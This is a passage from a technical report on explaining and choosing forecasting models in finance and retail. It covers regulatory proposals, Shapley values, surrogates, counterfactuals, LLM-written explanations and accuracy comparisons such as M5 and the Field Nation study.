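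Breeden (2026), in *How Understanding Forecast Uncertainty Resolves the Explainability Problem in Machine Learning Models*, proposes using uncertainty to decide which model to rely on. A complex model can predict well for some cases and hardly at all for others, so the firm first checks how uncertain the model's forecast is for the case at hand. If the uncertainty is low enough, the firm uses the forecast and can then look for an explanation. If not, it falls back on a simpler model such as logistic regression. Breeden sees no point in explaining a forecast that is too uncertain to use.

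As a last safeguard, the retailer could automatically switch every product to last year's figures whenever the model's average error stays above 20% for three weeks. If the error jumps from 7% to 30%, the retailer loses an extra 230 × $5 = $1,150 per product each week. Over three weeks and 2,000 products, that costs $6.9 million, less than half of what the model saves in a year.

This arithmetic works because the retailer learns its error every week. A bank forecasting losses on ten-year loans may wait years to find out that its model is wrong, and a cut-off on the tunnel forecast would take effect only after the tunnel had opened. Monitoring also does not show what caused the error, so staff may have to use the fallback model for some time while they look for it.

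### The Financial Stability Institute's proposal

In September 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute proposed that regulators could accept safeguards like these in place of some explainability. The proposal does not represent the position of the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' organisation that published it. For critical decisions, they would still start from models that are explainable by design, or from black-box models with good enough explanation methods. They would also ask firms to avoid unnecessary complexity. A developer who wanted to use a complex model would have to show how much better it performed than simpler alternatives across scenarios with substantially different inputs.

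Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest that regulators could allow a complex model that does not fully meet explainability standards if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. They argue that banning such models could keep banks and insurers from using tools that would help them manage risk and serve customers better.

The exemption would apply only when the model falls short on explainability to a limited degree, and regulators would consider how risky its use is. The firm would need safeguards, such as frequent tests of the model's consistency, some of them by outsiders, and ongoing checks on its output. It might also need tighter control of its data and more human oversight to make up for the missing explanation. Circuit breakers could stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected situations. If errors could seriously harm the firm or its customers,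 the firm would have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as it found a relevant flaw.

The proposal does not define "significantly better", so its effect would depend largely on how strictly supervisors read the phrase. If they required a lead that was unlikely to be due to chance, many apparent winners would probably fail. In the *4Cast Lab* trial, about a third of the winners failed this test when forecasting one period ahead, and more than three-quarters failed it at twelve periods ahead. A model that makes thousands of short-term forecasts could gather enough evidence within months, but a model for rare or very long-term decisions probably never could.

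Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that banks use to meet regulatory requirements, such as loan-loss provisions or minimum capital, the funding a bank must have to absorb losses. A bank can operate with less capital if its model underestimates its risks, so it benefits from errors in that direction. Banning complex models here would be simple, but it would give banks less reason to develop better ones. As a compromise, regulators could allow complex models only for certain types of risk and loan, or apply a stricter output floor, a lower limit on the figure a bank's own model can produce.

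Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement is based, are $100 billion under the regulators' standard method and $60 billion under the bank's own model. Basel III, the current international rules, sets a floor of 72.5% of the standard figure, so the bank has to use $72.5 billion. If the floor for black-box models were 85%, it would have to use $85 billion. This would limit how much the bank could gain from a model that underestimates its risks, even if nobody found the mistake.

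## The case for explaining a black-box model after the fact

Output floors and circuit breakers limit the damage a black-box model can do, but they do not help a controller who has to explain in a meeting why the estimated cost of a car went up. Some regulators and forecasters would therefore keep the accurate model and add a post-hoc explanation that is good enough for the people who have to answer for the forecast.

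Rudin objects that an imperfect explanation of a black-box model must be wrong somewhere. Supporters of explaining such models after the fact accept that the explanation will sometimes fail to match the model, and want the firm to measure how often.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt that one method can explain a complex model to everyone, and suggest that regulators may have to require several. They cite guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors under which an insurer could use a complex system only with explanation tools. If the risks are high or the tools too limited, the insurer could consider a simpler model.

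Institutions with a lot at stake already use black-box forecasts. The European Central Bank uses a quantile regression forest, which combines many decision trees to estimate a range of outcomes. The model helps the bank's economists forecast inflation and assess the risks around their main outlook, and it can pick up non-linear relationships that traditional economic models often leave out. A central bank has to justify its view of inflation in public, so it can hardly use such a model without some explanation of its output.

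### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised his method in 1953 to share a team's winnings among players who had contributed different amounts. In forecasting, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the forecast and a reference forecast.

Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100 in a week with neither a promotion nor a holiday, 130 with only the promotion, 120 with only the holiday, and 190 with both. The firm wants to explain the 90-unit increase from 100 to 190. The amount the promotion adds depends on whether the holiday is already in the forecast, so the method averages the amounts from both orders.

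| Order | Promotion adds | Holiday adds |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion first, then holiday | 130 − 100 = 30 | 190 − 130 = 60 |
| Holiday first, then promotion | 190 − 120 = 70 | 120 − 100 = 20 |
| Average | 50 | 40 |

The method attributes 50 units to the promotion and 40 to the holiday, for a total of 90. On its own, the promotion would add 30 units and the holiday 20. The other 40 appear only when the two coincide, and the method splits them equally.

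The general formula for input *i* in a model with *n* inputs is:

Shapley value of *i* = sum over all groups *S* of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is any group of the other inputs, including the empty group, |*S*| is the number of inputs in it, and *f*(*S*) is the forecast when the model has only those inputs. The first bracket is the weight given to *S*, which is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is the amount *i* adds to the forecast when it joins *S*. With two inputs, both weights are 1/2, as in the table.

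Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, two inputs that always add the same amount get equal shares, and an input that never changes the forecast gets nothing. Fourth, if a forecast is the sum of two models' outputs, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two models. The first condition probably matters most in a finance department, where people expect the parts of a number to add up.

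The amount of calculation grows quickly because the number of groups doubles with every input. Two inputs require four forecasts, and 20 require more than a million. For the 461 inputs in Hammann's cost model, an exact calculation by brute force is impossible. The usual software, SHAP, either samples some of the groups, so the answer varies a little between runs, or uses a faster method that works only for tree models.

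Most models also cannot run with an input missing. The software usually fills the gap with values from other records, which can create unrealistic combinations, as *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) points out. At the carmaker, the model might price a car that has a head-up display but lacks the special windscreen it requires. An analyst can instead fill the gap with values that normally accompany the known ones. *TempShap* (2026) calls this a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". The first shows how the model responds to each input, even on cars nobody could build. The second keeps the cars realistic but can credit an input the model never uses, if that input usually appears alongside one it does use.

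### What the reference point does

A Shapley value explains the difference between a forecast and another forecast chosen for comparison, and it can change a great deal with that choice. In the table below, the forecast being explained is always 190. The last row assumes that a quarter of all weeks have a promotion and a tenth have a holiday, independently of each other.

| Reference | Reference forecast | Gap to explain | Promotion | Holiday |
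|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week with neither | 100 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Same holiday last year, no promotion | 120 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Ordinary week with the promotion | 130 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Average of all weeks | 110.5 | 79.5 | 39 | 40.5 |

The promotion's share ranges from 0 to 70, although the model and the forecast are the same. When the baseline is the average week, a common default in the software, the holiday gets a slightly larger share than the promotion. No actual week in this example has the average forecast of 110.5. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects to using the average because it may describe a case that nobody who knows the business would expect.

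According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately. An input's contribution can change sign with the reference. A price of €9 raises the sales forecast compared with a price of €10 and lowers it compared with €8. One sensible rule, from *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), is to pick a reference that matches the case being explained on whatever the user cannot change. A marketing manager cannot move a holiday, so the useful reference is the one in the second row, which includes the holiday. That reference also makes the promotion look best, so a firm should settle on a reference before anyone sees the results.

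A poor reference does the most harm when a firm explains many products with one model. Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, give the example of three products that sell about 1,180, 117 and 12 units a week. If the reference is their average, about 436, the inputs for the smallest product have to explain why it sells 424 fewer units. That difference hides any effect of price or season. Zhao and Ma instead measure each forecast against that product's average, in units of the product's usual variation, and then convert the results back into sales.

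### Models that imitate the black box

A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to reproduce a black box's forecasts rather than to predict actual sales. One popular version, LIME, approximates the black box around a single forecast. It changes the inputs slightly many times, records how the forecast changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

Zhao and Ma, who work on supply-chain software at Amazon, used a surrogate to explain forecasts from AutoGluon, which combines several very different models, such as exponential smoothing, neural networks and the foundation model Chronos. No single explanation method suits all of them. When Zhao and Ma scrambled the inputs to the whole ensemble, as Breiman did with his forest, the results were unstable.

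They then trained boosted trees to reproduce AutoGluon's forecasts of daily sales for 70 departments in Walmart stores. They gave the trees inputs that a planner would recognise, such as the month, recent sales and the trend, and computed Shapley values for the trees. This surrogate is itself too complicated to read, but Shapley values are quick to calculate for trees.

An explanation of a surrogate is useful only if the surrogate makes nearly the same forecasts as the original model, a property called fidelity. Zhao and Ma compared the two on the last 28 days of data. Their charts show a close match overall, but they give no summary figure. They also tested the explanations by adding an artificial price effect of known size to the sales data and retraining the surrogate. The Shapley values for price had a correlation of 0.961 with the true effect. This shows that the method can recover at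 least the direction and relative size of one simple effect. Zhao and Ma warn against assuming that it does as well with the original inputs or with effects that depend on each other.

They scored each sales history on forecastability, meaning how much regular pattern it contains, and compared the score with that of random noise of the same length. Their most useful result for a planner may be that series with higher scores had more accurate forecasts, and that the surrogate imitated AutoGluon better on them. The surrogate followed AutoGluon closely for household goods in one Californian store, but visibly diverged from it for hobby products in a Texan store.

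| Level of sales data | Series | Better than noise |
|---|---|---|
| Store | 10 | 100% |
| Department within a store | 70 | 94.3% |
| Single product | 3,049 | 16.3% |

A firm could use the score to decide which forecasts to explain. It would flag about five out of six individual products, the level at which a buyer is most likely to ask for a reason. To be honest about those products, the firm would have to say that their sales are mostly unpredictable.

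If the surrogate forecasts 120 and the real model forecasts 130, the contributions will not add up to the figure in the budget. Zhao and Ma offer an optional fix, multiplying every contribution by the same factor. With a reference of 100, the factor is 30/20 = 1.5, so a promotion worth 12 units becomes worth 18. They admit that this has no theoretical support. It hides the surrogate's error, so a firm that does this should also report the size of that error.

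### Counterfactuals and budget limits

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would produce a different forecast. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think this form may suit ordinary consumers better than technical detail, such as when a bank tells a rejected mortgage applicant how much less debt would have led to approval.

It also suits a manager with a spending limit. Suppose a black-box model forecasts that a delivery firm's costs next month will be €520,000, against a budget of €500,000. An analyst reruns the model with different inputs and finds three changes that would each bring the forecast just below the budget: 300 fewer overtime hours, five fewer agency drivers, or fuel that costs 20 cents less per litre. To compare them, the analyst divides each change by that input's usual monthly variation. If overtime usually varies by 200 hours, agency drivers by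 five and fuel by 5 cents, the results are 1.5, 1 and 4. The smallest change is therefore to hire five fewer drivers. The largest is the lower fuel price, which the manager can't control.

The result shows which changes would lower the forecast, but those changes may not lower the cost. If the firm has hired fewer agency drivers mainly in quiet months, the model may associate fewer drivers with low costs. Cutting drivers in a busy month could then increase overtime. This is the same tow-bar problem, and a post-hoc explanation does not remove it.

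*ConTex* (Voets, Tercan and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem for forecasts that cover several periods. The user sets a lower and an upper limit for each period, and the method looks for the smallest change to the input data that keeps the forecast between them. For a budget, the upper limit is the amount available. The method penalises the size of the change and the number of past periods it alters, to keep the answer short enough to read.

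ConTex trains one neural network to propose these changes for any series. ForecastCF, an earlier method from *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (2023), runs a new search for each series. Voets and colleagues compared them on four forecasting models and four data sets, and ConTex hit the target more often in all 16 combinations. In one test on noisy daily data, 97% of ConTex's forecast periods fell within the limits, against 52% for ForecastCF. ConTex took 0.007 seconds per series, while ForecastCF took between half a minute and two minutes. However, ConTex's changes to the data were nearly four times as large in that test, and the method does not guarantee that the altered history is realistic.

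The only input in these tests is the series' own past, so the method works by changing past values. A company can't act on the results directly, because it can't change what it spent last month, although Voets and colleagues describe them as guidance for action. A finance team could still use them as a check. If the forecast would fall below the limit had last month's spending been 15% lower, an analyst can look in last month's figures for a one-off bill that the model has treated as a trend.

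### Past periods

Most forecasting models rely heavily on the recent past, so an explanation has to show which past periods mattered. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, did this for forecasts of electricity demand in south-western Germany. Time-series foundation models accept histories of any length, so the researchers could withhold data without having to fill the gaps with values from other records.

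They divided the inputs into seven groups: the last day, the rest of the last week, the three weeks before that, everything earlier, holidays, temperature and sunshine. Seven groups have 128 combinations, few enough to run them all. The reference was average demand over roughly the past year. One explanation took about five seconds with the model Chronos-2 and about six minutes with another, TabPFN-TS. Past demand accounted for 89% of the total contributions in Chronos-2 and 87% in TabPFN-TS.

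Chronos-2 forecast demand well, with an average error of 2.44%, against 5.24% for a baseline that repeated the last day of the same type, although all the models had the advantage of using the actual weather. The explanations were most useful for a day when the forecast was wrong. On 7 January, the first working day after the Christmas holidays, Chronos-2 forecast too little demand. The holiday input had correctly raised the forecast, but the low demand of the day before had lowered it. Hertel and colleagues suggest adding inputs for long weekends and school holidays.

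A forecast for next month may depend on different data from a forecast for next year. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) therefore produces a grid that shows how much each past period influenced the forecast for each future one. *TempShap* divides the model's error, instead of its forecast, among the inputs, so an analyst can see when an input made the forecasts more accurate, and how far ahead it helped. A firm that pays for outside data, such as an economic index, could use this to check whether the data is worth the price.

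### Product hierarchies and intervals

Large companies forecast at many levels, from one product in one country up to a whole industry, and the forecasts have to add up across levels. In *Hierarchical Industrial Demand Forecasting with Temporal and Uncertainty Explanations*, Kamarthi, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem with the chemical company Dow, whose monthly sales data has 20,022 series in eight levels. To explain a single forecast, an ordinary method would have to measure the influence of every other series on it, which is slow and very noisy.

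Their shortcut calculates influence only between neighbouring levels, then multiplies the values along the path. If a product's influence on its regional total is 0.5, and the region's influence on the company total is 0.4, the product's influence on the company total is about 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Explaining the forecasts for the full hierarchy took 123.5 seconds with the shortcut and 6,114.8 seconds (about an hour and three-quarters) without it.

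Nobody knows the true explanation of a real sales forecast, so Kamarthi and colleagues planted artificial patterns in the Dow data and in three public data sets. They trained four forecasting models on the altered data, then checked whether four standard explanation methods identified the planted patterns. On the Dow data, the shortcut raised the average score by 62.0% with patterns in all the variables, including outside business indicators, and by 12.3% with patterns only in sales.

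These are improvements on low scores. One test measured whether the explanation picked out the right outside indicator. On the Dow data, even with the shortcut, the four methods were right between 22% and 48% of the time, depending on the method and the type of pattern. A planner who used them to find which economic indicator was behind a forecast would have been wrong more often than right.

Kamarthi and colleagues also explain the width of the interval. Ordinary methods explain a single number, so the researchers take points from the upper part of the forecast range, such as the level that demand should stay below 90% of the time, and explain each as a separate forecast. With Shapley values, a firm could explain the width by subtraction. If a promotion adds 60 units to the top of the range and 20 to the bottom, it makes the interval 40 units wider. On the Dow data, the shortcut improved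 these explanations by 26.0% on average.

A case at Dow shows why this might be worth doing. Sales of some of its heating products peaked regularly until the company stopped working with a major customer around the start of 2020. A model that had seen only the older data forecast more peaks, with a narrow range. Once it had the newer data, its forecasts were low and the range was wide. The explanation showed that the model was giving equal weight to the periods with and without peaks. A planner who knows that the customer has gone can see that the range is wide because the model still allows for those peaks, and can override the forecast or leave out the older data.

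### Explanations written by language models

Someone still has to put a table of contributions into words, and companies often pay analysts to do this. In *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026) tried to automate this work with language models. They tested the method on forecasts of the NASDAQ-100, an American share index, and on freight prices from the shipping-data company Vortexa.

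Their system first has a language model read analysts' past reports and list the factors the analysts used, each with a supporting passage. It groups similar factors, such as unemployment and jobless claims, and a person helps match each group to current data or news. A program then converts the data into short descriptions of trends and changes, because language models handle long lists of numbers badly. Finally, a language model writes a report from this evidence and the forecast.

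The researchers checked the reports for readability, contradictions and persuasiveness. To find contradictions, a language model compared each claim with a list of accepted statements, such as that a sustained rise in interest rates cannot push share prices up. This catches some nonsense, but it can also reject claims that depart from the textbook, which the market does not always follow. To judge persuasiveness, a language model compared pairs of reports. It chose the human analysts' reports over those of the smaller model, gpt-4o-mini, in 70% of comparisons. It rated the stronger model, o3, as better than the analysts half the time and equal to them the other half, but there were only five o3 reports. Three human readers, who looked at three reports, generally found them coherent but complained of jargon and excessive detail. Both language models are now old, and newer ones would probably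 write better reports.

The language model has no access to how the forecasting model works, and better writing would not solve this main problem. It receives a forecast and searches for outside evidence that would justify it. If the forecast rose because of a data error, the report would still give an economic reason for the rise. The sample report that Mundhra and colleagues published is dated 29 November 2024 but gives a share price for 5 December as if it were already known, probably because the system had supplied predicted prices along with real ones.

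A finance team could use a language model more safely by giving it a table of Shapley values and asking it only to turn them into sentences. A simple program could then check that every number in the text appears in the table. The text would be no more accurate than the table, but it would at least describe the forecasting model.

### What a finance team can do with these methods

The most immediate use of these explanations is finding mistakes in the data. Suppose the model forecasts sales of 190 for a week when the buyer expected about 120 because of a holiday. The Shapley values show that a promotion is adding 50 units, but the firm has not planned one. Somebody copied last year's calendar and forgot to remove the promotion. When the analyst corrects the entry, the forecast falls by 70 rather than 50, to 120, because the promotion's Shapley value included only half of the extra sales the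 model predicted from the promotion and holiday coinciding. Analysts should therefore rerun the model after a correction instead of subtracting the contribution by hand.

The same method can break a budget variance, the gap between a planned and an actual figure, into its causes. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) applies it to loan losses, which banks forecast with separate models for how many borrowers default, how much the bank loses on each default, and how many borrowers repay early. In a simplified example without early repayment, a bank with $1 billion in loans expects borrowers to default on 2% of that amount and expects to lose 40% of the defaulted amount, or $8 million. Instead, borrowers default on 3% and the bank loses 50% of that, or $15 million.

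When an analyst corrects one figure at a time, each model's share of the $7 million gap depends on the order. Correcting the default rate first raises the loss from $8 million to $12 million, so the default model gets $4 million of the gap and the model for the loss on each default gets $3 million. Correcting the loss on each default first gives the default model $5 million and the other model $2 million. The Shapley values are the averages, $4.5 million and $2.5 million. Using them keeps the team behind either model from shifting blame to the other by choosing the order. The bank can also use them to decide which model to examine first, although they don't explain why more borrowers defaulted.

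Finance teams also track ratios, such as profit margin, which they cannot add up across departments. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) extends the Shapley method to such ratios, dividing a change among both the business units and the figures that make up the ratio.

Finally, a saved explanation gives reviewers a record of the reasons for a decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a firm's documents should let supervisors assess why a model made a specific prediction. Firms refit their models regularly, so an explanation produced a year later, after a forecast has failed, might describe a different model from the one people relied on. The firm should therefore store each important forecast with its input data, the model version, the contributions and any override. It should also store the reference point, because the promotion in the earlier example could be worth anything from 0 to 70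 units depending on that choice.

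## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

A firm that forecasts with an interpretable model doesn't need Shapley values or surrogate models to explain its forecasts, but its errors may be larger. The difference depends on what the firm is forecasting, how much data it has, and whether it needs one total or thousands of separate figures. Most of the evidence comes from sales forecasting, where researchers can test many methods on the same thousands of series.

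### The Walmart competition

In 2020, 5,507 teams entered M5, a competition to forecast 28 days of Walmart's sales. The data covered 3,049 products in ten American stores, along with prices and special events. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), who ran the contest, report the results in *The M5 Accuracy competition*. Their strongest benchmark was exponential smoothing, with a formula chosen automatically for each product in each store. They added up these forecasts to get totals for stores, states and the whole data set.

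The winning team scored 22.4% better than this benchmark. The team averaged the forecasts of several boosted-tree models, as Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) note in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, a comparison of retail methods. The score averaged the errors over 12 levels, from one product in one store up to total sales, and gave more weight to products that brought in more money.

The accuracy that a firm seems to give up by using smoothing, about a fifth, is measured against the best of more than five thousand attempts. Kolassa points out that only 7.5% of the teams beat the smoothing benchmark, and more than half did worse than the naive forecast. The winner had a smaller squared error than smoothing on only 58.5% of the series, and smoothing beat all five top teams on 19.3%. Kolassa suggests, half seriously, that a firm start by assuming a 7.5% chance of beating smoothing with machine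 learning. He concedes that some teams may have lost interest after their first try, and most teams submitted only once.

Choosing among complex models was also hard. If every team had chosen as its final entry the best forecast it submitted during the contest, 12.2% of teams would have beaten smoothing. Makridakis and colleagues think many teams chose badly because they relied on misleading tests on past data. A firm has the same problem when it picks a model for next year.

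The 50 best teams' advantage over smoothing also depended on the level of aggregation, averaging 40% on total sales, about 23% at some middle levels, and 3% on individual products. Kolassa adds that Walmart's sales are easier to forecast by smoothing than most retailers' because Walmart runs few promotions.

### One company, 25 methods

Islam and Mohammed work for Field Nation, a marketplace for on-site technicians. The company forecasts each month by adjusting the figure from the same month of last year for recent momentum, a calculation that anyone with last year's accounts can check. For example, if last November brought in $10 million and recent months have run 8% above the year before, the forecast for the coming November is $10.8 million.

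The study tested the method against 24 others on monthly spending from January 2021 to July 2026. For individual customers, it made six-month forecasts from eight starting dates and scored them on later months only. Only 1,887 customers had enough history to be included. For the company total, it compared 19 of the 25 methods from 22 starting dates. Five of the other six need many series to learn from, so they could not run on a single total.

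On the company total, the firm's own method ranked 2nd of 19. No method was significantly better, and ten were significantly worse. On individual customers, the same method ranked 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. The table shows some of the per-customer scores, where lower is better.

| Method | Type | Average scaled error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | neural network trained on all customers | 0.806 |
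| TimesFM 2.5 | foundation model | 0.831 |
| IMAPA | average of simple smoothing forecasts, for irregular demand | 0.838 |
| Three-month weighted average | simple formula | 0.850 |
| Exponential smoothing, chosen automatically | simple formula | 0.879 |
| CatBoost | the best of three boosted-tree models | 0.901 |
| Straight-line trend | simple formula | 0.908 |
| Last year's month adjusted for momentum | simple formula, in use at the firm | 1.090 |

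The three-month weighted average is among the easiest forecasts to follow. Its error was 5.5% higher than the best neural network's, and it beat every boosted-tree model. Switching to it would give Field Nation about 85% of the improvement that the neural network offers over the current method. The trees probably did poorly because the data recorded little besides past spending, and boosted trees are most useful when they can learn from other inputs, such as prices.

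For customers who order rarely but in similar amounts, the three best methods were all simple statistical ones, while a neural network came first for the other types of customer. Islam and Mohammed also found that the most accurate method for single-number forecasts ranked only eleventh for the quality of its prediction intervals.

For each customer, the firm uses a rule that tests every method on the customer's past data, drops those that are too biased, and averages the forecasts of the three best. Islam and Mohammed compared this rule with always using last year's adjusted figure and with picking the best method in hindsight. The rule closed 55% of the gap between these two benchmarks, and using DeepAR for every customer closed 52%. A manager can explain how the rule selects methods, though some of those methods are black boxes.

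The data come from one company, and its own staff ran the tests. But the data are private, so none of the foundation models can have seen them in training. Islam and Mohammed repeated the comparison on monthly totals of the Walmart data, testing a similar formula against 11 other methods. The formula ranked 2nd of 12 on total sales and last on individual products. A form of exponential smoothing did best on individual products, narrowly ahead of two foundation models.

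### Why totals are easier to forecast

The ranking reverses because customers' ups and downs largely cancel out in the company's total. Suppose 100 customers of equal size each vary independently by 32% around their average from month to month. Their total then varies by only 32/√100 = 3.2%. At Field Nation, the total moves by 7% of its average level in a typical month and the median customer by 32%. The variations don't cancel completely, probably because customers share seasons and a few large accounts make up much of the total.

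This leaves a smooth seasonal pattern, so last November's total is a good guide to this November's. But a single customer's spending last November may have been unusual. If a customer spent $90,000 on a one-off project that month, the firm's method forecasts about $90,000 again, while a three-month average ignores the project.

The M5 results seem to contradict this, since the best teams gained most on the total and almost nothing on individual products. Islam and Mohammed attribute the difference to the competitors, because M5 attracted much stronger machine-learning models than the simple methods in their first test on the same data. The benchmark probably matters too. M5's organisers forecast each product separately and added up the results, and a weekly pattern is hard to detect in a product that sells a few units a week. Field Nation's method works directly on the total, where the pattern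 is easy to see, so some simple methods can do well on a total, though not all will.

A board usually approves a budget for the whole company, and the Field Nation results suggest that the board can plan that total with a formula it understands and lose little or no accuracy. The test on the total used only 126 monthly errors, so it could have missed a small advantage for a more complex method.

The formula's good record on the total does not extend to the parts, however. If a firm forecasts $10 million for each of two regions, and they bring in $13 million and $7 million, the total is right but the firm has hired technicians in the wrong place. When Islam and Mohammed split the customers into five groups by size, each with more than a thousand customers, last year's adjusted figure fell from 2nd to 14th of 19 methods. When customers were assigned to five groups at random, it fell only to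 6th. A board that sets budgets by region or business unit should ask for the method's record at that level.

### Foundation models and data they have already seen

Time-series foundation models are hard to test fairly because developers train them on the same large public collections that researchers draw their tests from.

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 data sets through the development of 22 models. Only 6% had never appeared in any model's training. The developers of Lag-Llama and Timer trained them on a set of Australian electricity data that the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used as unseen test data. Such overlaps are easy to miss because the same data circulate under different names. A model can also benefit from related data. For example, a model trained on German share prices during the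 2020 crash has learned when the crash came, which would help it "forecast" American share prices for the same weeks.

Researchers disagree about how much overlap between training and test data inflates the scores. Aksu and colleagues, who built the *GIFT-Eval* benchmark (2024), compared the original foundation model Moirai with a version they trained on data that excluded their test data. On the data sets where the original's training data overlapped with the tests, the original usually scored better, and its advantage grew with the length of the forecast.

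Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) found a smaller effect in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* Chronos forecast rainfall records in its training files no better than records from neighbouring gauges that were not in them. After adjusting for how hard each record was to forecast, the largest advantage consistent with their data was between 5% and 6%. They also planted copies of series in the training data of several models. Most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures to a copied series before they forecast it noticeably better, while Chronos would have been trained on each day of the rainfall records about once. If this holds for other kinds of data, contamination could explain a lead of a few percent on a public benchmark, but probably not one of 20%.

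Google released its newest foundation model of this kind, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, avoided the contamination problem by generating 7,200 new series from nine known processes, such as a seasonal pattern, a sudden jump in level, and growth that flattens out. Each series had 24 to 200 observations, and each method forecast the next 12. The methods included exponential smoothing and ARIMA, which predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors. Both are short formulas, although reading an ARIMA model takes some statistical training.

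TimesFM-3 was the most accurate in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and a classical method was in the other 20. On a seasonal series with at least four years of monthly data, automatic ARIMA had errors 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. With only two years, automatic ARIMA could not estimate a seasonal pattern and chose a formula without one, so its errors were much larger than TimesFM-3's. But repeating last year's figures was more accurate than both.

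TimesFM-3 was the safer choice when nobody knew which method would suit the data. Its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a combination, while every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best in at least one combination. Part of that advantage arose because the method based on last year's figures did well on the two-year series, where the researchers had specified in advance that the data were seasonal. In a variant with randomised series, where the classical methods had to detect seasonality from the data, the worst cases were about equal, at 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for ARIMA.

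TimesFM-3's advantage disappeared over longer periods. In one test, the true series had levelled off at about 200, but the model forecast a decline to 128 over the next 48 months. Two other foundation models made the same error. Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish why, because nobody can trace the decline through 330 million parameters. A controller who saw such a decline in an ARIMA forecast could at least look for the coefficients responsible.

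They also forecast 101 monthly economic series for January 2025 to June 2026, after the period covered by TimesFM-3's documented training data. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average error, 0.540, compared with 0.607 for TimesFM-3, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. TimesFM-3 did worse on a few series where it extended a recent movement too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. Google licenses TimesFM-3's weights only for non-commercial use, so a company that prefers the model faces a legal obstacle.

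### Shops that run promotions

Iyer and Dabbeeru tested the main types of model on public data from four retailers, including Walmart, a Chicago grocery chain and a chain in Ecuador. They forecast every product in every store, eight weeks ahead on weekly data or 28 days ahead on daily data, and summed the results to higher levels. The table gives the scaled error averaged over all levels; lower is better. The last column is for an average of boosted trees and the researchers' own neural network.

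| Data | Last season's sales | Exponential smoothing | Boosted trees | Trees and neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers | 1.374 | 0.836 | 0.702 | 0.687 |
| Bottled juice | 1.279 | 0.878 | 0.581 | 0.551 |
| Cheese | 1.187 | 0.742 | 0.532 | 0.477 |
| Frozen entrees | 0.677 | 0.549 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| Soft drinks | 1.001 | 0.617 | 0.680 | 0.650 |
| Snack crackers | 1.399 | 0.698 | 0.778 | 0.790 |
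| Breakfast foods | 1.038 | 0.693 | 0.494 | 0.469 |
| Walmart | 1.146 | 0.945 | 0.697 | 0.658 |
| Ecuadorian chain | 0.662 | 0.570 | 0.448 | 0.403 |

Boosted trees beat exponential smoothing by 16% to 38% on seven of the nine data sets. Smoothing did better by about 10% on the other two, soft drinks and snack crackers. A grocer that insisted on smoothing would often give up much more accuracy than Field Nation would by using a weighted average.

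Some of this difference comes from information rather than complexity. The trees' inputs included the shops' planned prices and promotions, and the smoothing formula's did not. When Iyer and Dabbeeru changed those inputs to show no planned promotion or price cut, the trees' error for breakfast products in individual stores rose from 0.563 to about 0.80. (Trees retrained without that information would probably lose less accuracy.) A regression with coefficients for price and promotions could use the same information and stay readable, but the study did not include one. On the Walmart data, removing the planned prices and promotions made almost no difference, and the trees still beat smoothing by 26%. That is close to the M5 winner's margin, so a gap of about a quarter on this data seems to come from something other than promotions.

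The trees also had a weakness that would not show up in an average over past periods. Iyer and Dabbeeru kept a fifth of the products out of training and then forecast them from their recent sales. The trees' forecasts for these products were between 66% and 93% of actual sales, mostly because the trees relied on product labels that were not in their training data. Removing the labels improved the forecasts for new products but worsened those for familiar ones. A moving average cannot fail in this way, because it uses only the product's own sales.

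For annual budgets, the researchers also forecast 52 weeks ahead on seven of the data sets. On Walmart's sales, the trees had an error of 0.839, about 21% lower than the 1.064 from repeating last year's sales. Two foundation models, TimesFM and Chronos, did far worse than that baseline, with errors of 1.708 and 1.843.

The trees and the neural network achieved their good results after a search for the best settings that took 4,305 hours of computer time. For the trees, how much a setting helped on the periods used for the search barely predicted how much it helped on the next period (the correlation was 0.05). Iyer and Dabbeeru advise retailers to repeat the whole comparison on their own data, including the methods that performed worse.

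### Tables of cases and one-off projects

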